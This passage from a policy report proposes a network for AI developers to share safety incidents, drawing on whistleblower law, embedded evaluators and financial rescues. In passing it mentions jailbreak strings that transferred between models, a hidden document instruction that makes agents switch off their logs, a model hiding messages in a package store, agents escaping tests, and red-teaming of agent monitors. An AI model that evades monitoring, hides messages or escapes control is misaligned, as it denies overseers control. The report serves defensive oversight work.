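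CAISI is the most plausible agency to play NASA's role, since it has the expertise and cannot fine anyone. The protection should cover only the report, so investigators could still obtain the same facts from the company's logs. A company should lose the protection if it acted deliberately, reported late, failed to warn people in danger or continued the test. The FTC could bind itself to these terms without waiting for Congress, much as the FAA did. State attorneys general would have to agree separately, or the protection would do little for a company based in California.

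### Which official to call first

During an incident, the first call should go to whoever can stop the harm soonest, which is rarely a regulator. The person handling the incident should go down this list and stop at the first line that fits.

| What has happened | First call | Next official |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could soon die or suffer serious injury | Police or emergency services where those people are | The FBI, if a weapon or an attack is involved |
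| An agent or intruder is in someone else's system | The system's owner | The owner's national cyber agency |
| Someone has stolen weights or is inside the developer's network | The FBI, or the equivalent police force abroad | The national cyber agency |
| A model shows a dangerous capability or deceives its monitors, with no victim | CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute | The other institute, if the model is on sale in both countries |
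| A test has exposed a flaw in other people's software | The software's maker | The US cybersecurity agency, through its reporting site |

According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, that site has been VINCE-NT since 17 November 2026, and the agency no longer takes reports through the older portal.

The order of the lines matters when a finding fits two of them. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with a pathogen would normally go to CAISI. If the logs show that a stranger has already used it, that person may be planning an attack, so the finding goes to the FBI first.

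While one person makes the calls, a lawyer should handle the legal reports separately, recording when the company first had reason to believe that something had happened and working out which deadlines apply. In a case like the Medicare one, the first call would go to the people who run the portal and the second to Australia's cyber agency, even if no American or European law required a report. The caller needs to say only what happened, what to switch off and how to reach the company, and should leave questions of blame for later.

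## Bringing in independent researchers and evaluators

Academics, security specialists and evaluators who work with several developers often find weaknesses in AI models. They can compare different companies' products, and they don't risk losing sales by reporting problems. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Each company knows its own results, but METR is one of the few organisations that could tell whether the two share a weakness.

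Most outsiders can't test a model before its release. A developer can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. When they find something serious, they often don't know whom to tell.

### Why telling one company isn't enough

Researchers usually report a flaw in ordinary software to its developer under an embargo. This works well when one company owns the faulty code, but language models share weaknesses because developers train them in similar ways. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that made openly available models obey harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though rarely on Claude. Reporting them only to OpenAI would have left Google's users exposed.

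A model flaw is also harder to declare fixed. A developer can add a filter or train the model to refuse more often, but it usually can't prove that no rewording of the attack will work.

In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. They found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. A researcher who wants every affected company to know must therefore file several reports, and the forms differ widely. One of OpenAI's has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has 53. Google's vulnerability programme accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Many of the researchers consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

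### What has come of the 2025 proposals

At an October 2024 workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, many speakers wanted more legal protection for outside testers and more standardised testing, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). In March 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors, turned such ideas into a plan for a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith testers, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer affected.

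Work on the standard report has progressed the most. Reporters using FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts, first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool doesn't accept reports of such material, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime, and directs reporters to the proper authorities instead. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter then picks recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the tool sends each one picked the same machine-readable report.

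Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they describe the public version as an early demonstration.

Companies still mostly decide for themselves whether to offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish testers who follow agreed rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of an auditing institute called AVERI, proposes safe harbours that require testers to disclose flaws responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and obey other laws. In return, the developer would neither sue them nor suspend their accounts. Testers would not have blanket immunity, since they might later have to show that they had met these conditions.

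A developer's promise not to suspend researchers' accounts matters as much as its promise not to sue them. A researcher who tries hundreds of jailbreaks looks just like an attacker to an automated monitor, and one who sends a model millions of questions looks like a company copying it. Developers can make both promises in their terms of service without waiting for a law. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether getting a model to explain how to make a poison counts as security research.

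The coordinator is the least developed part of the plan. FLARE-AI delivers reports but by default keeps no copy, so nobody notices when two researchers report the same flaw or follows up when a developer doesn't reply. Longpre and colleagues had good reason to design it this way, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. A sharing network already has to protect such a store, so its desk could join FLARE-AI's list of recipients. The desk could then pass reports on to other developers likely to have the same flaw, and tell the researcher which developers have received each one.

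### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

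The companies have so far granted very different terms. The terms in this table come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
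| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its findings, without approval | Narrowly defined details; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves | Anything it doesn't approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Two reports | Confidential details, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
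| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, although it may suggest names. It also can't publish what those staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that a truly independent investigation would not leave the company so much control. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz agrees that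 the terms break Altman's promise, though he welcomes the work because the evaluators are credible.

Anthropic has gone further with METR and encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Accenture is a weaker choice of evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially. Yet Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

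The largest gap for a sharing network is that these terms deal with publication, which comes weeks or months after a discovery. Suppose Transluce finds that an unreleased OpenAI model hides messages in a package store that other developers also use. Transluce can't publish the finding because the model is unreleased. It can complain to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its announcement mentions no right to warn another developer or a regulator, so OpenAI's rivals would not hear of the problem if OpenAI did nothing.

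Evaluators brief officials on work they have already published. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack five weeks after METR's report on it. Evaluators can also report on several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A report of this kind suits slow-moving problems, such as weak monitoring, but would be too slow for a live attack.

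Because the UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, it can presumably alert British officials more easily than a private evaluator could. But it hasn't published its testing agreements, so outsiders can't tell what it may pass on to other developers or governments.

A short clause would close the gap by letting an evaluator who has told a company about a danger to others alert the network's desk if the company hasn't warned the people at risk within a day. The evaluator's warning would omit the method and any trade secret. Companies will worry about false alarms, and an evaluator can misread an internal log, but the day's delay gives the company time to correct a mistake. If the company disagrees with the warning, the desk can say so in it.

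### Staff who want to warn outsiders

An employee may see a danger before any evaluator does, but confidentiality agreements usually forbid telling anyone outside the company. Until May 2024 OpenAI also pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

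The law now protects some of these warnings.

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | Anyone who reveals a trade secret to report a suspected crime or other breach of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence | In force since 2016 |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
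| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Employees, former staff, contractors and suppliers' workers | The employer or authorities; the public if they fail to act or danger is imminent | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees, former staff and contractors | The employer, regulators and Congress | Introduced in May 2025 |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the act protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. A software engineer who notices an escaped agent by chance may not count as a safety employee. Outside evaluators are not covered either, as LawAI has noted. The European rules suit evaluators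 better because they include contractors, but they protect only reports of legal breaches, and many near misses break no law.

None of these laws lists rival developers, victims or sharing networks among those an employee may safely tell. An OpenAI engineer who had phoned Hugging Face in July 2026 could not have relied on SB 53 for protection. The network's members can fix part of this by contract, with each promising not to discipline or sue any employee who, in good faith, tells the outside chair about a danger without describing the method.

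The chair would then have to protect the employee's identity. If the chair asked only that company about a specific fault, its managers would know that someone had talked. The chair can instead ask every member the same question, such as whether any of their agents has reached the internet from a test in the past month. This takes longer than asking the company directly, so if people are in immediate danger, the chair should warn them first and accept that the company may guess the source.

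### A closed circle or a wider one

Some outsiders have weaker security than a large company, which makes a leak more likely. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, and it deserves credit for publishing the incidents, but a university laboratory might not have noticed them. When more organizations hold the findings, there are also more files for a court or regulator to demand, as the FTC's inquiry into METR suggests.

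Outsiders who depend on a company's goodwill can become less independent, too. The company chooses its evaluators, decides how much they see and can decline to renew the arrangement, so an evaluator that hopes for better access next year has a reason to soften its findings. It helps when evaluators disclose what was withheld. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and in a 2025 review METR tried to mark the conclusions that rested on evidence readers couldn't see. Legal requirements for audits and access would help more. Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice already obliges its signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access.

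A closed circle of developers avoids these problems, but its members have no reason to report a weakness that embarrasses them all. The network can therefore handle outsiders as it would a larger membership, by accepting reports from almost anyone but restricting who can read them. Accepting a student's report, for example, doesn't give the student access to anyone else's secrets.

### Who sees what

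Anthropic's three tiers of access are a useful starting point, but they cover only one company's information, and Anthropic decides who belongs in each tier. A network needs tiers for findings that concern several companies. The outside chair should assign people to them based on what each person needs to know, how well they protect information and whether they have a conflict of interest.

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student finds that a hidden instruction in a shared document makes agents from three developers switch off their activity logs.

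| Who | What they normally see | What they see in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The person who reports a flaw | The progress of their own report | Which developers the desk has told, what they have done, and the date for publication |
| Registered researchers, who have proved their identity and signed the rules | Summaries without the method, and the method after repair | A request to report any agent whose logs stop unexpectedly |
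| Evaluators assigned to the case | Full details of that case | The hidden instruction, so that they can test it on all three products and on others |
| Evaluators embedded at an affected developer | The same, plus the records their contract opens to them | Whether anyone has used the trick on the developer's internal agents |
| Security leads at affected developers | Full details of flaws in their own products | The hidden instruction, within hours |
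| The desk and the outside chair | Everything sent to the network | Everything |

If the evaluators' tests show that a fourth developer has the same flaw, its security lead also receives the instruction. The other members get the summary, with a suggestion to check that an agent can't control its own logs.

Assigned evaluators should read the details on the network's own computers, much as METR's staff work on Anthropic's hardware. A small laboratory could then take part without protecting them on its own systems. A developer may object to an evaluator who does other business with a rival, but it should give the chair its reasons in writing. It should not be able to remove anyone from a case about its own product.

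The student needs different treatment, because they have no obligations to the network and could post the instruction online tonight. The desk should offer them credit, a safe harbour from all three developers and a firm publication date. If a developer asks for more time, the chair can extend that date once, with the student's agreement.

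## Convening rivals and officials within hours: financial rescues from 1998 to 2008

Recipients of most safety warnings can respond on their own, by blocking a prompt, searching a log or deleting a program, but some emergencies end only if several competitors act together. In September 1998 officials in New York brought the creditors of a failing investment fund into one room, and the creditors reached a deal in about a day and a half. Ten years later officials failed to rescue Lehman Brothers by the same method, in the same building and with many of the same firms.

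### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. It looked for similar bonds whose prices had drifted apart, bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. The profit on each trade was small, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the end of 1997 it held $28 of assets for every dollar of its own money, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). At that ratio, a fall of less than 4% in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' stake. The fund also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of about $1.4 trillion, though it could lose much less than that on them.

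The partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Banks competed for the fund's business and trusted its reputation instead of checking its finances. On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors rushed into the safest bonds, which widened the gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow, in many countries at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month.

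Several agencies already had some relevant information. The futures regulator had a financial statement from LTCM showing its borrowing and more than $1 trillion of derivatives, but it was checking for breaches of its own rules. The Fed had surveyed banks about hedge funds and heard nothing alarming. The securities regulator heard rumours in August and asked the brokers it supervised, but the loans came from their sister companies, over which it had no authority. None of the three thought its information important enough to pass on. GAO doubted that even full cooperation would have revealed the danger, because the regulators subtracted collateral when they measured each bank's exposure, which made LTCM look like a small customer. Until days before the end, each creditor knew how much it had lent but not the fund's total size.

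### From Friday's phone calls to Wednesday's deal

The most detailed official account comes from the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the arm of the central bank that deals with Wall Street. McDonough (1998) described the rescue to Congress eight days after the deal:

- **Friday 18 September.** McDonough phones senior bankers about the markets, and all of them raise LTCM. The fund, which has failed to find new investors, offers to show him its figures.
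- **Sunday 20 September.** Peter Fisher, head of the New York Fed's markets group, visits the fund's offices in Connecticut with a Treasury official. They learn that its positions are much larger than the market imagines.
- **Monday 21 September.** The New York Fed contacts Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan. The fund loses another $500 million.
- **Tuesday 22 September.** The three firms meet early in the morning, and the Swiss bank UBS joins them. Two working groups study whether banks could take over the fund's bonds and shares directly, while a third drafts a joint investment. By the afternoon the first two have given up. At 8:30 p.m. a wider group of firms hears the draft.
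- **Wednesday 23 September.** The 10 a.m. meeting stops when a rival offer appears. It resumes shortly after 1 p.m., and about five hours later 14 firms agree to invest.

According to GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), eleven firms contributed about $300 million each, Société Générale $125 million, and Paribas and Lehman Brothers $100 million each, for a total of about $3.6 billion. In return they received 90% of the fund, and six of them sent staff to supervise it. Bear Stearns, the broker that handled the fund's trades, and Crédit Agricole declined to take part. The partners' stake fell from $1.6 billion at the start of 1998 to $30 million by November. By December 1999 the fund had returned the banks' money.

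The rival offer came from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG. They would have paid $250 million for the fund's portfolio and invested about $4 billion in it. LTCM had about an hour to reply. The partners said they needed their investors' approval and couldn't get it in time, and the bidders withdrew.

Goldman was therefore bidding against a rescue it was helping to design. McDonough still suspended the joint plan because everyone had agreed that an outright buyer would be better. When LTCM raised legal doubts about the bid, he advised it that "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush". He later described this as "as close to the edge as any central banker should ever go".

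The banks also had a financial reason to agree. According to estimates reported by GAO, a collapse would have cost creditors $300 million to $500 million each, so most firms were investing roughly what they expected to lose anyway, with a good chance of getting it back. But investing made sense only if enough other firms did too, and meeting in one room let each firm see that they would.

### Criticisms of the rescue

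McDonough insisted that his staff had pressed nobody, promised nothing and spent no public money. CNNfn's *Fed chief defends bailout* (1998) reports that the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, also defended the intervention, saying that markets seizing up could have damaged many economies. GAO found no evidence of direct pressure but thought that a call from the New York Fed might itself have pressured the firms. The Fed supervised three of the 14 firms, and at least ten had business applications, including mergers, that needed its approval then or later.

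Critics also suspected a favour to insiders, since one partner had been the Fed's vice chairman until 1994. Paul Volcker, who led the Fed before Greenspan, asked why the government should use its weight to help a private investor. The consortium kept the partners on as managers, for a fee and a share of future profits. But the partners had lost nearly everything they had invested, which weakens the charge of favouritism.

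The rescue may also have encouraged other firms to take risks. Some people in the industry told GAO that large institutions would now expect the Fed to step in for them. Fed officials thought the creditors probably wouldn't have cooperated without the Fed's involvement. That supports their decision, but it also gives other reckless firms a reason to expect help.

The public record of these meetings is thin. The main official account comes from the man who convened them, and GAO relied largely on interviews with participants and on testimony like his. A convener of AI developers should have someone outside the companies record who attended, what each party promised and when, and publish the notes after a fixed period.

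### What the banks built afterwards

In January 1999 twelve large banks formed the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group to improve how they judged the firms they lent to and traded with. The group's report that summer proposed that banks give regulators the names of their largest debtors under a voluntary, informal and confidential arrangement, much like those among AI developers today. GAO objected that a firm could withhold information and that regulators couldn't check what they received. Surveys by the accountants Arthur Andersen found that banks had cut their dealings with hedge funds by mid-1999, but that these were already slowly rising again.

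A second shared problem appeared a few years later, when dealers were selling credit derivatives, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, faster than their back offices could process the paperwork. Many still confirmed trades by fax. Customers also passed contracts to other investors without telling the dealer, so a dealer could be wrong about who owed it money. The Policy Group alerted the Fed to the backlog.

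In September 2005 Timothy Geithner, McDonough's successor, called in 14 dealers, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, along with their regulators. No dealer could fix the problem alone, because both sides must confirm a trade, and a dealer that banned unannounced transfers risked losing customers to its rivals. The dealers agreed on common targets and sent regulators figures on their progress. Within about a year they had cut the number of long-overdue confirmations by more than four-fifths.

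The 2005 effort is probably a better model for everyday work on AI safety than the rescue itself. If every developer had test environments whose isolation from the internet nobody had recently checked, an official could ask each company how many it had, agree with all of them on a date for reaching zero, and collect the figure every month. The 2005 effort made the records accurate but didn't address whether the contracts themselves were dangerous, and in 2008 contracts of this kind nearly destroyed AIG.

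### Bear Stearns in March 2008

Ten years after refusing to join the LTCM consortium, Bear Stearns ran out of cash. By the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, so many lenders had withdrawn their money that it expected to file for bankruptcy the next morning. *Too Big to Fail*, by the New York Fed's top lawyer (Baxter, 2010), explains how the Fed kept the firm open with a loan on Friday and, with the Treasury, helped to arrange its sale to JPMorgan over the weekend.

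Officials didn't need a consortium this time, because they had one healthy buyer for Bear Stearns. The Fed lent about $29 billion to finance assets that JPMorgan didn't want to take on by itself. JPMorgan also guaranteed Bear's trading obligations until the purchase closed in June, so other firms kept trading with Bear. The need for such a guarantee came up again in September, when officials were looking for a buyer for Lehman Brothers.

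### What officials knew about Lehman

After Bear Stearns, officials and investors saw Lehman as the next firm likely to fail. The New York Fed placed two monitors in each of the four remaining large investment banks and tested whether the banks had enough cash to survive a run. But by August regulators realised they knew too little about Lehman's derivatives, according to *September 2008*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. Lehman had more than 900,000 contracts, compared with about 20,000 transactions at LTCM. It published their total value but not who was on the other side or when payments were due.

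Officials could have collected this information. The Policy Group had already recommended a "default management group" of senior executives who would work with regulators to prepare for a large firm's failure. But New York Fed staff feared that merely asking for Lehman's contracts would send a "huge negative signal". One meeting with Lehman "caused a stir", and officials had to promise to ask other firms too. Forming the management group seemed less provocative, but staff worried that even this could "spook the market". In early September they were drafting a letter to Lehman and planning to ask a Goldman Sachs executive to organise the group, but Lehman collapsed before they could do either.

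An AI developer might likewise take a sudden request for its logs as an accusation, and if the request leaked, the public could conclude that something was wrong. An urgent request attracts less attention if the convener already asks every developer for the same basic information every few months.

### The Lehman weekend

The heads of the large Wall Street banks met at the New York Fed at 6:45 p.m. on Friday 12 September 2008. Chris Wright Media's *Anatomy of a disaster* (2020) reports that the organisers left out Richard Fuld of Lehman and the executives leading the two possible buyers, Bank of America and Barclays. Fuld had helped to negotiate the LTCM deal at the New York Fed, according to The Independent's *Crash of a titan*.

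The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, opened by saying there would be no public money. Baxter recalls that officials then gave the bankers the tasks of financing the assets that no buyer wanted and preparing for Lehman's bankruptcy in case the financing failed.

The bankers couldn't agree whether Lehman was solvent, because they didn't believe its valuation of its property investments. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the commission years later that he still didn't know. The bankers nevertheless came close to a deal. Baxter says that by Sunday they had agreed to provide about $30 billion, although nobody had settled the structure. According to CNN's *The last days of Lehman* (2008), one participant remembered "a doable deal on the table". But the commission's summary says that the consortium failed to agree. The two accounts may differ only over whether an unfinished deal counts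 as an agreement.

The $30 billion was useless unless someone took over the rest of Lehman. On Saturday Bank of America abandoned Lehman and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. That left Barclays as the only potential buyer, and it would have had to guarantee Lehman's trading obligations until the purchase closed, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. British rules required a shareholder vote on the guarantee, which would have taken days at least.

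**The British position.** Baxter asked through lawyers whether the British authorities would waive the vote, and they wouldn't. Callum McCarthy, chairman of the British financial regulator, told Geithner by phone that Sunday that there was no British solution unless the US explicitly guaranteed Lehman's trades, according to Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers*. The Bank of England thought that British banks were already short of capital, and one of its officials called the Barclays plan "crackers", according to the Taipei Times (2009). The newspaper lists the British demand for a large guarantee among Paulson's problems on Saturday, but Baxter says that officials in New York learned of Barclays' difficulty only on Sunday. Either way, the bankers spent much of the weekend on a plan that a foreign regulator could veto, with nobody from that regulator present.

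Ben Bernanke, who then led the Fed, later testified that saving Lehman would have meant "breaking the law". Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) sets this beside the economist Laurence Ball's argument that Lehman had "ample collateral" for a loan that would have prevented its sudden bankruptcy. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because Baxter's legal argument is that the Fed couldn't give the unlimited, unsecured guarantee the Barclays deal needed, while Ball is writing about a secured loan to keep Lehman running. Baxter thought that such a loan would only have fed a run. Two days after refusing to help Lehman, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, on the grounds that AIG had good collateral. To people outside the negotiations, officials seemed to have dropped their rule against using public money after one weekend.

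In 1998 the creditors could easily absorb their losses. By September 2008 most of the bankers in the room were worried about their own firms' survival, which gave them good reason not to lend a rival cash they might soon need themselves. Bernanke told the commission that all but one of the large firms that came under pressure in that period were at serious risk of failing.

Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. The second task proved useful, because the Fed kept lending to Lehman's American brokerage so it could wind down its trades, and Barclays bought most of that business within days. Lehman's London brokerage had no such help and went straight into administration, the British form of insolvency, which trapped its customers' positions.

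### Currency swap lines

Central banks cooperated much better than commercial banks. After Lehman failed, banks stopped lending dollars to one another, and many European banks could not replace the dollars they had borrowed to buy American assets. Only the Fed could create dollars, but it lacked the European Central Bank's (ECB's) ability to judge which European banks were sound.

A currency swap line lets the Fed supply dollars to foreign banks without lending to them directly. The Fed gives the European Central Bank (ECB) dollars in exchange for euros, and the two agree to reverse the exchange on a fixed date at the same rate, with interest. The ECB then lends the dollars to its own banks and takes the loss if one of them doesn't repay. The Fed had opened lines with the ECB and the Swiss central bank in December 2007. Three days after Lehman's bankruptcy, it enlarged them and added the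 central banks of Britain, Japan and Canada. By the end of October 2008, 14 central banks had lines. In December they were using almost $600 billion, and the Fed lost nothing on the swaps.

The central banks could move this fast because they had used similar contracts since the 1960s and had set up emergency ones within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Their heads also knew one another from regular meetings in Switzerland. McDonough had spent the early hours of 23 September 1998 calling foreign central bankers about LTCM.

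National AI institutes could divide their work in a similar way. If an American developer's agent attacked hospitals in several countries, the US institute could get the technical details from the developer, and each of the other institutes could pass them to the hospitals it knows. The institutes would need to agree on the wording and handling rules beforehand.

### Crisis management groups and the bank failures of 2023

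After 2008 the G20 governments had regulators set up a crisis management group for each of the world's most important banks. Each group includes the supervisors, central banks and other authorities from the countries where the bank does most of its business. They agree in advance how to wind the bank up and what information they will share. This is meant to prevent a repeat of the weekend in September 2008 when US officials learned on the Sunday that British regulators objected to Barclays buying Lehman Brothers.

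The best evidence so far on how crisis management groups perform comes from Credit Suisse in March 2023. Its group had been preparing for months as customers withdrew their money. On Sunday 19 March the Swiss government set the wind-up plan aside and had UBS buy the bank for 3 billion francs. It used an emergency decree to avoid shareholder votes at both banks. The need for such a vote had stopped Barclays from buying Lehman Brothers in 2008.

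The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates these groups, concluded that autumn that Swiss authorities could have carried out the prepared plan. It was reviewing its own system, so its conclusion deserves some caution, and no one has used such a plan on a bank of this size. The groups may still have helped by making the authorities familiar with the bank and one another. The emergency route also led to litigation, and in 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked the authority to wipe out about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds. The regulator and UBS appealed.

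Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, wasn't important enough internationally to have a crisis management group. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, which would have left a group little time to meet. A few days later, eleven large American banks attempted a joint rescue like the one in 1998 by depositing $30 billion in First Republic, a weakened rival. First Republic still failed on 1 May, because the deposits didn't make up its losses or bring back the customers who had left.

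### How much of this would work for AI

The table compares the two weekends with an AI emergency in which an agent has escaped and is attacking other companies' systems.

| | LTCM, 1998 | Lehman, 2008 | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | New York Fed | Treasury, New York Fed and securities regulator | Nobody agreed yet |
| Who had the information | Officials and four core firms, after visits to the fund | Nobody had all of it | Developer, with parts held by cloud companies and victims |
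| Who had to agree | The fund and enough of its creditors | The banks, a buyer, its shareholders and a foreign regulator | Developer, cloud companies and perhaps another government |
| What a rival lost by refusing | About $300 million to $500 million | A large, unknown amount | Possibly nothing |
| What could end the danger | $3.6 billion | A buyer able to give a guarantee | Finding and stopping every copy |

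The New York Fed had no authority over LTCM, but bankers came when it called because it spoke to them routinely, didn't compete with them and mattered to their business. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has some of these advantages but no money to lend and much less influence, so the developers should agree now, in writing, to attend meetings it calls. They should name the UK AI Security Institute as a substitute, in case the developer concerned is in a dispute with the US government. Any meeting also needs the antitrust precautions that apply whenever rivals talk.

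The rescue of LTCM became possible once its partners had opened their books to officials and creditors, whereas Lehman's rivals never trusted the figures they saw. Developers should therefore agree in advance that, during a serious incident, a small team of outside evaluators may read the relevant logs within hours. The team could tell the wider group what the AI agent is doing without revealing how the developer trained it.

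Each firm in 1998 sent people who could commit it to paying. The equivalent for AI is an agreed decision-maker who can stop a training run, close accounts or shut down servers without asking anyone else. The convener should also begin by listing everyone who can block the plan and getting them on the call. In 2008 that would have meant bringing in the British regulator on Friday night. Officials were right to give the bankers a second task, and an AI response should also have two groups working at once, one trying to stop the agent and the other warning the organisations it may reach next.

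AI developers won't share the creditors' motives. Every bank in 1998 could compare what it was paying with what it might lose. A developer whose rival has lost control of an agent can't make that calculation, and it may gain customers from the rival's embarrassment. It may fear stricter regulation of the whole industry, but that threat is vague and distant. Governments may have to create a more definite incentive, for example by requiring large developers to help when a recognised convener asks.

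Money could solve LTCM's problem, whichever banks supplied it. In an AI emergency, rivals would have to contribute more specific help, such as engineers, computing power and searches of their own systems. None of these can recall stolen model weights, so a joint meeting would be more useful when an agent is still running or several companies share a flaw.

Speed is the other obstacle. The New York Fed took five days to get from McDonough's first calls to a deal, and LTCM's troubles had been common knowledge for more than two weeks before that. The attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, so a convener who waited to gather chief executives in one room would have missed it. The first meeting has to be a phone call, within an hour or two of the alarm, among people who already have permission to act.

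## Running the network and checking that it works

A phone call within an hour of an alarm helps only if the number is still right and the person who answers knows what to do. People change jobs, and their successors may never hear about the network, so a neglected network can stop working months before anyone notices.

### The routine work

Trusted Introducer, which has kept a directory of European computer-incident teams since 2000, is a good model for keeping contact details up to date. Its rules, in the OpenCSIRT Foundation's *Invitation Package for TI “Accredited” Status* (2025), require each team to register two representatives and report new contact details within two weeks. Every four months the staff check that each team's entry is still correct. A team that ignores reminders and a formal notice is suspended, and the staff tell all the other teams. If the internet fails, the scheme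 can send alerts by text message and recorded phone call.

An AI network has far fewer members to look after, so it can be stricter.

| Task | How often | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Duty roster | Weekly rotation | Each member names a duty officer and a deputy, including for holidays |
| Contact check | Monthly | The desk confirms names, phone numbers and encryption keys; members report changes by the next working day |
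| Call test | Monthly, at a random hour | The desk rings every duty phone and times the answers |
| Low-stakes exchange | Every week or two | Members swap something small, such as a setting that caused a false alarm |
| Handover | When a contact leaves | The leaver introduces a successor on a call, and the desk removes the leaver's access that day |
| Full exercise | Every one or two years | Members work through a simulated incident |
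| Scope review | Yearly | Members and the outside chair add or drop kinds of finding |

The duty phone should belong to the role, so that its number survives a resignation.

Call tests are necessary because a listed contact may not be reading messages. eduGAIN, which links university login systems around the world, tested 61 security contacts in late 2025, soon after making them compulsory for its national members. It emailed each contact at a random time and asked for the answer to a simple sum. eduGAIN (2025) reports that 36 replied within the week allowed, all but one of them within a day. Earlier tests had response rates of 75% to 86%, and eduGAIN suspects that the newly added sum put some people off.

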